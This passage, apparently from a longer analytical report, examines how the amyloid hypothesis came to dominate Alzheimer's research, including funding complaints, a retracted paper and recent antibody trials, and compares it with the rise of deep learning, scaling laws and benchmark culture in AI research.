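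Industry also favored amyloid. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to found a company to treat inflammation, told Begley, "If you weren't doing amyloid, you could barely get a meeting." One industry scientist explained that an executive whose amyloid drug failed could say that the leading academics had recommended it, an excuse not available to an executive who had backed something else.

Neve described her experience of the grant system in *Rachael Neve* (2022), an essay for the Good Science Project. In 1987 her laboratory was one of the first four to isolate the APP gene's coding sequence. Two years later she and Bruce Yankner reported that C99 killed cultured nerve cells and that amyloid-beta, tested in the same experiment, did not. When Neve tried to renew her grant, her programme officer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, advised her to add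 a "pro-amyloid collaborator". The renewal took three years and succeeded only because the officer made an exception for a score that was too low. Private donors kept the laboratory open in the late 1990s, and Neve eventually turned to making viruses that carry genes into the brain.

Neve also reviewed applications for the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, which asked each pair of reviewers to agree on a score. She would give an original proposal 9, and a supporter of the amyloid hypothesis would give it 1. If they compromised on 5, the proposal ranked below a conventional one that both reviewers scored 7. This system would disadvantage unusual ideas even if every reviewer were fair. Neve did not think every reviewer was fair, and remembers some being angry with applicants who rejected the hypothesis.

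These accounts are detailed and consistent, but they come mostly from people who lost out. Most grant proposals fail, including many on amyloid, and nobody has compared how equally good proposals from the two camps fared. In Neve's case, reviewers who doubted the C99 idea also had published evidence to cite. Yankner reported in 1990 that amyloid-beta itself could kill nerve cells, and Behl, now a critic of the hypothesis, remembers Yankner's work as a reason he and others took up amyloid. But Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a prominent supporter who helped to formulate the hypothesis, accepts part of the complaint. He told Begley he had "no doubt" that broader research would have brought more progress, though he denied that anyone had set out to block it.

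It is hard to say what the rivals would have achieved. Daniel Alkon, a former NIH laboratory head, told Begley that without amyloid's dominance the field would be 10 or 15 years further ahead. Companies had turned down his own drug, bryostatin, because they wanted proof that it stopped amyloid. Bryostatin failed a second trial a few months after Begley's article appeared. The evidence for the C99 idea is mixed. Semagacestat blocks the second cut, which leaves more C99 in the cell, and this might explain why the drug made people worse. But verubecestat blocks the first cut and should reduce C99, and it didn't help either. Nixon's group has since linked C99 to failing lysosomes. This suggests that Neve's work deserved more support than it got, but not that it would have produced a treatment by 2019.

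### How large was amyloid's share?

The best figures are for drug development. Quanta Magazine reports that between 2002 and 2012, amyloid was the target of 48% of the Alzheimer's drugs in development and 65.6% of the clinical trials, while 9% of the drugs targeted tau. If we treat each target as a framing, the Herfindahl index (H) for the trials was at least 0.656², or 0.43. The effective number of framings (1/H) was therefore at most 2.3, however the remaining trials were divided. Amyloid's share of trials has since fallen.

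There seems to be no reliable figure for amyloid's share of research grants before 2019. Tesi estimated that 90% of public, industry and charitable spending in 2015 was based on the assumption that removing amyloid was the way to succeed, but he was raising money for a competing idea and gave no method. *Science* reported that about half of the NIH's Alzheimer's spending in 2022, some $1.6 billion, went to projects that mention amyloid. The Alzheimer's Association says in *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* (2025) that under 14% of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023 had amyloid as their therapeutic target.

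The last two figures differ so much because one includes grants that mention amyloid without depending on the hypothesis, such as a study of inflammation that also measures plaques. The other can miss grants that do depend on it but have no therapeutic target, such as a study of how amyloid-beta damages nerve cells. The true share of grants that assumed the hypothesis probably lies between them. Both figures also include years after 2015, when Congress greatly increased the Alzheimer's budget and the NIH could afford more variety. That makes them weak evidence about the 1990s, when Neve was struggling to renew her grant.

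### The reply from the accused

Hardy replied as a "named member of this cabal" in a comment on Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). He wrote that he had chosen genetics because it is "agnostic as to disease cause", and had supported the amyloid hypothesis only after he and others found the mutations. This is a good answer to the claim that the hypothesis began as a prejudice, because a search through a family's genes could have pointed to any protein, and three searches led to the same pathway.

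It does not answer Neve or Itzhaki, who complained about how reviewers treated other ideas afterwards. On that point Hardy told Quanta Magazine that there had been "a kind of Darwinian competition of ideas" and that amyloid had won. The hypothesis did have an advantage unrelated to favouritism, because it specified a molecule, a gene and a way to attack the disease. Most rivals were vague, though partly because few people had worked on them. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, another leading supporter, blamed the small NIH budget and said that funders had rightly chosen the most promising studies. A small budget strengthens the case for concentrating money, but it also makes each wrong choice more harmful.

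### The 2006 paper and *Doctored*

The misconduct cases became public after Begley's article. The most important concerned a 2006 paper in *Nature* by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They reported an oligomer, or soluble cluster, of amyloid-beta called Aβ*56 in mice that produced the human protein. Young rats injected with it became much worse at remembering where a platform was hidden in a maze. The paper was welcome because it offered a way around the old objection that plaques matched symptoms badly, since soluble clusters could be doing the damage instead.

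In *Blots on a Field?* (2022), the journalist Charles Piller reported that Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, had found signs of tampering in more than 70 of Lesné's images, including some in the 2006 paper. The images showed Western blots, in which proteins form dark bands, and some bands appeared to be copies of others. Selkoe examined the evidence at *Science*'s request and could see no explanation other than manipulation for at least 12 or 15 images. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. Ashe and the other authors agreed to the retraction, except for Lesné, who later resigned from his university.

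Piller makes a much larger claim in his 2025 book *Doctored*, writing in an excerpt, *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure*, that fabricated data were "instrumental to keeping the amyloid hypothesis supreme". The dates are evidence against this. The 1991 mutation, the presenilin genes, the Elan vaccine and the first trial of an amyloid antibody all came before 2006. The evidence from the Icelandic variant came later but did not depend on Aβ*56. Schneider-Joseph checked the hundreds of papers in his notes and found very few that the fraud affected.

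The other cases in the book have even less to do with the hypothesis. Contributors to Alzforum point out that they concern Parkinson's disease, stroke and other subjects. One involves simufilam, a drug whose maker, Cassava Sciences, blamed Alzheimer's on a misfolded form of a different protein, filamin A. Cassava denied misconduct. Twenty-five researchers signed a letter accusing Piller of discrediting a whole field because of a few people. One of them was Tansey, and Begley had cited the way Tansey was treated in 2002 as evidence against the amyloid camp. Tansey's signature is consistent with Begley's account, because a field can treat rivals badly without resting on fraud.

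The paper did matter for research on oligomers. Piller reports that NIH support for studies labelled with "amyloid", "oligomer" and "Alzheimer's" rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021, roughly a tenth of its Alzheimer's spending. Much of that work was on other oligomers and might have happened anyway. Still, the paper has about 2,300 citations, at least 13 of them by Selkoe, which is hard to reconcile with Hardy's claim that it had "no great influence".

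Hardy also says that people at conferences doubted the result soon after it appeared. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's researcher then at the University of Kentucky, told Piller that several laboratories had looked for Aβ*56 without success and that few had published their failures. Selkoe was an exception, reporting in 2008 that he could not find it in human tissue or fluids. Insiders could therefore discount the paper, but for 16 years students and funders who relied on the journals had little reason to doubt it.

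## Anti-amyloid drugs and the widening of Alzheimer's research, 2019 to 2026

In March 2019 Biogen halted its trials of the antibody aducanumab, and amyloid seemed close to finished as a drug target. Sabbagh (2020), in *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020*, recalls that many companies then had to ask whether amyloid was still worth pursuing. The last trials of drugs that block the first cut of APP ended soon afterwards because of safety problems or poor results. In October Biogen announced that one of its two aducanumab trials had succeeded after all. American regulators approved the drug in 2021 despite the conflicting results, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

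Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed the disease in large trials. The effect was small, and researchers disagree about whether patients would notice it. Meanwhile, drug developers moved towards other targets, so the years since 2019 give some idea of what alternatives to amyloid could achieve if they had more support.

### Two successful trials

Lecanemab binds mainly to small clusters of amyloid-beta, while donanemab binds to established plaques. Patients receive either drug by infusion, lecanemab every two weeks and donanemab every four. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026) reviews the main trials, which enrolled people with early symptoms and confirmed amyloid in the brain.

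The lecanemab trial followed 1,795 people for 18 months. Its main outcome was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician rates the patient from 0 to 3 in each of six areas, such as memory, judgement and personal care, and adds up the scores. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean worse dementia. The average score started at about 3.2 and rose by 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab.

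Supporters usually describe this result as 27% slower decline, and sceptics as less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Both descriptions come from the same subtraction:

- 1.66 − 1.21 = 0.45 points
- 0.45 / 1.66 = 27% of the decline on placebo
- 0.45 / 18 = 2.5% of the scale

The 27% is the benefit as a share of what patients lost in 18 months, while the 2.5% is its share of the whole range from no impairment to the most severe dementia, which patients take many years to cross. If people on placebo worsened at a steady rate, they had lost 1.21 points after about 13 months, so lecanemab delayed the decline by about five months over the 18 months.

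The donanemab trial followed 1,736 people for 76 weeks. It reported results for everyone and for patients with low or medium levels of tau.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab, all patients | Donanemab, patients with less tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from placebo on the CDR-SB | 0.45 points | 0.70 points | 0.67 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% | 36% |

Treatment slowed decline by a larger percentage in patients with less tau than in the whole trial, but by slightly fewer points. These patients declined more slowly on placebo, by about 1.9 points against 2.4 for the whole trial, so a similar number of points made up a larger share of their decline. Percentages from different trials are hard to compare because their placebo groups can also decline at different rates.

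Both drugs can make the brain swell. Scans showed swelling in 12.6% of people on lecanemab, against 1.7% on placebo, and in 24.0% of people on donanemab, against 2.1% on placebo. The swelling usually caused no symptoms, but it did in 2.8% of the lecanemab group and 6.1% of the donanemab group, and in rare cases it is fatal. The ε4 version of the APOE gene, which makes Alzheimer's more likely, also raises the risk of swelling. On lecanemab, 5.4% of people without ε4 had swelling, compared with 32.6% of those with two copies.

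### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies* by Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026). The review pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. The reviewers called the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial" and the effect on everyday abilities "small at best". Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits and that future research should focus on other mechanisms.

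The review judged the drugs' effects "trivial" by comparing them with a threshold of importance, as Santos and da Silva (2026) explain in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*. The word does not mean that the drugs had no measurable effect. The average benefit was about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB. Published estimates of the smallest change that matters are about one point for people with mild cognitive impairment (memory problems that do not yet amount to dementia) and two points for people with mild dementia.

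These thresholds are hard to meet in an 18-month trial. People on placebo in the lecanemab trial declined by 1.66 points, so a drug would have had to prevent 60% of that decline to make a one-point difference. Even a drug that stopped the decline completely would have missed the two-point threshold. Falling short of a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a drug is useless, though this does not show that patients can notice a 0.45-point difference. The 1994 simvastatin trial settled more about cholesterol because its main outcome was death, so nobody had to decide how large a change on a rating scale would matter to patients.

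### Did pooling hide a real benefit?

Critics mainly objected that the review averaged successful drugs with failed ones. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 12 trials in the review of drugs that missed their main goals, three trials of aducanumab, and only two trials of drugs now in use. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Bart De Strooper of University College London said the review "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". John Hardy, who has consulted for the makers of both approved drugs, added that the successful therapies are the ones that remove amyloid.

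Santos and da Silva collected the figures needed to check this. Amyloid scans use the centiloid scale, on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of a patient with Alzheimer's. The figures for donanemab compare patients with their own earlier scans, while those for the other drugs compare them with patients on placebo. The trials also used slightly different cut-offs for counting a scan as clear.

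| Antibody | Trials in the review | Change in amyloid (centiloids) | Patients with clear scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donanemab | 1 | −88 | 80% |
| Lecanemab | 1 | −59 | 67% |
| Aducanumab, high dose | 3 | −64 and −54 | 48% and 31% |
| Gantenerumab | 4 | −66 and −56 | 28% and 27% |
| Bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab | 8 | No removal | – |

Eight of the 17 trials therefore tested drugs that removed no plaque, so their results cannot show what happens when a drug does remove it. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, add that about two-thirds of the variation in CDR-SB results reflected real differences between trials, not chance. Edo Richard, the review's senior author, cited "the absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit" in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs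 show no clinically meaningful effect*. But the review never analysed how much amyloid each drug removed, so the critics are right on this point.

They are less convincing about the size of the benefit. The approved drugs had larger effects than the review's average (0.45 and 0.67 points against 0.29), but both are still below the one-point threshold. An earlier analysis of only lecanemab and aducanumab found an average effect on the CDR-SB just one-sixth larger than the review's. The psychiatrist Robert Howard told the Science Media Centre that the benefits in the individual trials were already only about 2% of the tests' range. Nonino and colleagues made a similar reply to their critics in October. Lasserson and Sarkar (2026) summarise that reply in *Competing values, conflicting views* and stand by the review on Cochrane's behalf.

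Gantenerumab is an awkward case for Hardy because it lowered amyloid by about as much as lecanemab on average, yet its trials found no significant benefit. Supporters can answer that the benefit depends on complete removal, and only about a quarter of patients ended up with scans clear of amyloid. That may be true, but the trials were not designed to test it.

Santos and da Silva describe an analysis of the lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab trials that estimated a benefit of about 0.06 CDR-SB points for every 10 centiloids of amyloid removed. At that rate, removing a typical patient's entire 100 centiloids would reduce decline by about 0.6 points during a trial. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect thinking only through amyloid. If it is roughly right, amyloid does contribute to the decline, but by the time people have symptoms, most of the decline continues without it.

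### Longer and earlier treatment

A small benefit could still become worthwhile if it grew each year. Both companies kept treating patients after the main trials ended and gave the drug to those who had been on placebo, so early starters can be compared with people who began 18 months later. Howard said in April 2026 that the two groups no longer differed after three years. Santos and da Silva, however, report that at any given time, early starters on lecanemab were about 30% less likely than late starters to have worsened, and early starters on donanemab were 27% less likely to have moved to the next stage of the disease.

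These are the companies' own exploratory analyses, and only 464 of the 1,616 people treated with lecanemab had reached three years. Donanemab's advantage grew to 1.2 points after three years, but the comparison was with patients from outside the trial, who may have differed in other ways. Treated patients' decline did not slow over time.

Trials in people without symptoms are a better test of the amyloid hypothesis. If amyloid starts the disease and later stages continue without it, removing plaques early should help much more than removing them late. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing donanemab in 2,196 such people, and AHEAD 3-45 is testing lecanemab. Neither trial had reported results by September 2026. Roche has announced prevention trials as well.

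Earlier prevention trials cannot show whether removing plaques prevents Alzheimer's, because their drugs did not remove them. Amyloid kept rising in healthy volunteers who took solanezumab, and crenezumab failed to reduce it in people with a presenilin 1 mutation. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a more hopeful result for gantenerumab, which seemed to delay symptoms in people with inherited Alzheimer's, but the group was small.

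If the drugs in the new trials clear plaques and people still decline at the usual rate, that will be strong evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. Supporters could still argue that treatment should have begun even earlier, since amyloid can start to build up 25 years before symptoms. That argument would be hard to test, and much weaker than it was for earlier trials, whose volunteers already had dementia. A clear success would show that amyloid is a cause worth treating, but not that it is the only cause.

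### The drug pipeline

While these trials were under way, companies and universities began testing a wider range of drugs. Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) leads an annual count of the drugs in registered Alzheimer's trials. The shares below come from the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer’s Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) and UNLV (2026), which round some of them differently.

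| Target | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 33% | 18–20% |
| Tau | 6% | about 20% |
| Inflammation and the immune system | 6% | 18–20% |

Amyloid's share of the Alzheimer's drug pipeline fell from about 33% in 2016 to about 19% in 2026, mainly because the number of drugs with other targets grew. The pipeline had roughly 115 drugs in 2016, about 38 of them aimed at amyloid, and 158 in 2026, about 30 of them aimed at amyloid. If the number of amyloid drugs had stayed at 38, their share would still have fallen to 24%. Over the same period the number of tau drugs rose from about seven to more than 30.

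The 2026 drugs cover 17 aspects of the disease. Treating each aspect as a framing gives an effective number of framings between five and eight, depending on how the smaller groups divide. Between 2002 and 2012, when 48% of the drugs targeted amyloid, the effective number was at most about four. These numbers exaggerate the change a little, because tau research is only partly a rival to amyloid research. Tau is a later step in the amyloid cascade, so someone who believes amyloid starts the disease can also work on a tau drug.

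### What the other targets have delivered

The most promising result so far comes from a mid-stage trial that Biogen reported in July 2026. Its drug, diranersen, makes cells produce less tau. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*, calls the result the clearest evidence yet that such drugs might improve cognition, but notes that higher doses worked no better than lower ones. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 76 weeks, people on the 60-milligram dose had declined 26% more slowly on the CDR-SB than those on placebo. By week 96 the difference was 38%, or 1.09 points.

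This difference is larger than the one either amyloid antibody produced, but the evidence is much weaker. The trial missed its primary endpoint. Volpe's figures also come from the dose with the best results, and picking the best of several doses tends to exaggerate an effect. By week 96 participants knew they were getting the drug, and some of the original placebo group had received a dose of it. Biogen will need a larger trial to show the benefit is real.

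Other targets have done worse. Bernath and colleagues list large trials that found no clear benefit from semaglutide (a diabetes and obesity drug that researchers hoped would reduce inflammation), statins or common anti-inflammatory drugs. No tau drug has yet succeeded in a late-stage trial. Miziak, Pluta and Czuczwar (2026) find in *Current Possible Newer Pharmacological Treatment Options for Alzheimer's Disease* that promising laboratory results generally did not hold up in patients.

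These failures count against the idea that amyloid's dominance kept an effective drug from patients for decades. If one of the rival approaches had been an easy success, the extra trials since 2016 might have found it. But most of the failed drugs did not test the ideas that critics said had been neglected. Semaglutide and statins were existing drugs for other diseases, and their results are little evidence for or against Rachael Neve's work on C99 or Ralph Nixon's on lysosomes. Amyloid drugs also failed in trials for about two decades before lecanemab succeeded, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a rival approach after one or two failed trials.

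If diranersen works, critics could ask why only 6% of the pipeline targeted tau in 2016. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since drugs of this type were still new to brain medicine. American regulators approved the first one for a nervous system disease, nusinersen, only at the end of 2016.

### What caused the widening?

Failed trials are the best explanation for amyloid's shrinking share of the drugs in trials. *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* links the growth of other targets to these failures and reports that in January 2022 only 20 of the 143 drugs in trials, or 14%, targeted amyloid. The decline was already over by then. Aducanumab had recently faltered, and a whole class of drugs that block the first step in amyloid production had failed. Lecanemab's success later in 2022 did not reverse the change, since amyloid's share was 18% in both 2024 and 2026.

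The Alzheimer's Association attributes the pipeline's growth to public money. NIH funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias grew roughly sixfold between 2015 and 2023. The Association campaigned for those increases and is asking Congress for another $187 million, so it has an interest in this explanation. The timing only partly fits, because a new idea usually takes many years to get from a laboratory grant to a trial in patients, and the early increases could have produced only a few new drugs by 2022. The pipeline also shrank from 143 drugs in 2022 to 127 in 2024, while NIH funding was still high.

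Public money could have had a faster effect on drugs already approved for other diseases, which make up 35% of the pipeline. These drugs can enter trials quickly because doctors know they are reasonably safe, but companies have little reason to pay for trials of drugs whose patents have expired.

The critics' influence is the hardest to measure, because their best argument was the failed trials. Sharon Begley's article on the amyloid "cabal" appeared in 2019, three months after Biogen halted its trials, and Charles Piller's report on the doubtful images came out in 2022, after amyloid's share had fallen, so neither could have started the change. Hardy and other prominent supporters remained influential, so the field could widen without removing them. But it was slow to respond to bad results. Elan stopped its vaccine trial in 2002, and amyloid still accounted for a third of the pipeline 14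 years later.

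## Deep learning and scaling in AI research since the 1990s

Critics attacked the amyloid hypothesis because drugs based on it kept failing. They have made a similar complaint about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, even though it has succeeded at one task after another. Deep learning was an unfashionable alternative until 2012, but within a few years most AI research depended on it. Its history shows that a monoculture can form around an approach that works, and that it is then hard to tell what the field has missed.

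### The second lull

Backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, but by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. Koch and Peterson put this down mainly to how hard networks were to train. Researchers often had to adjust the settings by hand and start again, and each attempt was slow.

One popular alternative was the support vector machine. Given two groups of examples, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find. The theory behind the method also gave limits on how often it would be wrong on new examples. Support vector machines did better on many tests of the time too, so researchers had good reasons to choose them.

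Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that gave the impression neural networks had become a backwater. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers "a lot of stigma around deep learning".

This lull was milder than the one in the 1970s. Different families of methods were popular at different times, and neural networks continued to compete with them. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the common story that researchers had largely abandoned image-recognition networks before 2012. It cites a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest, which a group of such networks won with about a third as many errors as the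 nearest rival program.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another team.

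*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes a network with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training adjusts). Yann LeCun had published nearly the same design in 1989, but with only about 10,000 parameters. The Toronto team could train a much larger network because it had ImageNet's pictures and used graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once.

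Neither the hardware nor the data was available in the 1990s. Researchers did not show that GPUs could greatly speed up neural network training until about 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. More support for neural networks during the lull might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, but probably not by decades.

The field then changed quickly. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. From 2013, an extra ten points of similarity was associated with a citation rank nearly two percentile points lower, although researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more papers. Those who had been successful before 2012 adapted more slowly. The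 association with citations is small and may not be causal, but it suggests that leaders in the older methods did not keep their advantage by staying with those methods.

### Scaling laws

Researchers soon found that larger networks trained on more data kept improving. A scaling law is a formula that predicts by how much. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this one:

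L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of words and word parts in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because text is partly unpredictable.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion word parts of text, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94. The table compares this model, Chinchilla, with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and with a hypothetical model that has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each word part.

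| Model | Parameters | Training text | Calculations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |

The formula implied that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on a wide range of tests.

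The last row shows why people disagree about scaling. A hundred times as much computing lowers the predicted loss by only 6%. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told Koch and Peterson that training runs had become a hundred times more expensive while the models were "maybe 2X better". But loss is a poor guide to usefulness, because a small drop can come with a large change in what a model can do.

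Scaling laws also made spending on larger models easier to justify, because a company can estimate the improvement before it pays for the training run. Nobody can do that for an untested idea. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because some improvement was guaranteed. A cautious manager would therefore choose scaling over a rival approach with the same average payoff, even without any prejudice against the rival.

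### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. He named two such methods, search and learning.

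"The Bitter Lesson" does not claim that neural networks are the only way to learn, or that language models are the best use of computing power. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models follow the essay's lesson, because they imitate what people have written rather than learning from their own experience.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design that Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses in networks like AlexNet. It relies on operations that GPUs perform inefficiently, so it was hard to test at a useful size.

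Both arguments could be right. Methods that can use more computing power tend to win, as Sutton says, but existing chips affect which methods can use it. A method's success then attracts money for more chips that suit it, which widens its lead. A fair test would require chips designed for a rival method, and few investors will pay for those until they have seen the method work.

### One standard for success

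Koch and Peterson blame AI's monoculture largely on benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a benchmark's four parts: a prediction task, a data set split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. DARPA adopted this system in the 1980s, as enthusiasm for symbolic AI faded. In its first contest, in 1987, a statistical speech recogniser narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical approach won a larger contest easily the next year, and the two results settled a years-long debate over which approach was better.

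Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s judged methods in several ways. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. As leading conferences came to expect record scores, the safest plan for a researcher was to slightly improve the current best system, usually a deep network.

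Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers used each method from 1993 to 2018. The number of deep learning papers began rising rapidly in 2013, while the number using other methods stayed level. They treat that level output as a decline, because the field was growing fast. But a falling share does not mean people were driven out. If researchers using other methods publish 1,000 papers every year while deep learning grows from 200 papers a year to 9,000, the other methods' share drops from 83% to 10% without anyone leaving. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, most of the leading American neural network groups gave up the subject.

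In *Position*, a conference paper on the limits of benchmarks, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that a dominant standard puts ideas whose value appears later at a disadvantage. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems led until about 2014. A new approach had to compete immediately with systems that engineers had tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually showed neural translation to be better. The early networks also lacked computing power and data, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the standard caused.

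Benchmarks can also help outsiders. Wilson thinks that without them the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. Anyone could compare AlexNet's error rate with those of other systems, so its team did not have to persuade people that neural networks were elegant. This helps a rival approach that scores higher on the accepted test, but not one with a different aim, such as building systems whose decisions people can understand.

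That difference led to a public quarrel in 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for earlier work, compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun answered that sticking to methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

A few organisations have a large influence on what the field measures. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch reports that about a dozen institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks developers highlight are supposed to measure knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test science and mathematics, and argues that these benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

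### Has AI research become narrower?

The most detailed attempt to measure this is by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected 1.84 million papers posted to a large online archive up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort their summaries into more than 500 topics. They then calculated three kinds of diversity:

- Balance measures how evenly papers are spread across topics, using the Herfindahl index or entropy.
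- Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. In its basic form, it is the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly, then mostly levelled off too. AI research became more varied during deep learning's first years of success, so the title's "narrowing" is an overstatement for most of the period. Some versions of the measures show a decline at the end, but the data for 2020 cover only part of the year.

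Counting topics can also miss the narrowing that critics worry about. Researchers who use the same sort of network to read X-rays, translate French and steer cars cover three topics with one method. Topic diversity could rise while diversity of methods fell, which may have happened between 2012 and 2017.

Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with other institutions. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, those with a company author were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and computer hardware, and did less work on health, ethics and symbolic methods.

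The difference between companies and universities is less clear when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse in most of their 18 estimates, but only five were statistically significant. Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft.

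Companies may matter more through their influence on others. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average as other papers, even after adjusting for subject and year. Universities also took part in 60% of these company papers. These figures fit the idea that companies steer the field, but popular work attracts citations whoever does it. Klinger and colleagues say they did not test what caused the pattern.

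Deep learning has also spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad research areas. The use of older statistical methods that help researchers explain a result, such as linear and logistic regression, has grown more slowly than output or stagnated.

### The costs of unification

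*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) distinguishes two steps in this convergence. First, around 2015, deep learning displaced other methods, at least in language and vision. Then one kind of neural network, the transformer, replaced many of the others. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, and it is now also used for images, speech and protein structures.

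Many researchers welcomed this as unification, which scientists generally value. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the usual case for unification does not apply to deep learning. Physicists expect one theory to cover many phenomena because all matter consists of the same particles, but the success of transformers at both translation and vision does not show that the two tasks have a common basis.

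The brain does handle both, but Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that artificial networks have mostly become less like it as they improved. Researchers chose methods that worked, whether or not they resembled the brain's. Backpropagation changes each weight using information from the whole network, while brain cells seem to learn from local signals. Networks whose units fire in brief spikes, as brain cells do, use less energy but never caught on, largely because they run poorly on standard chips.

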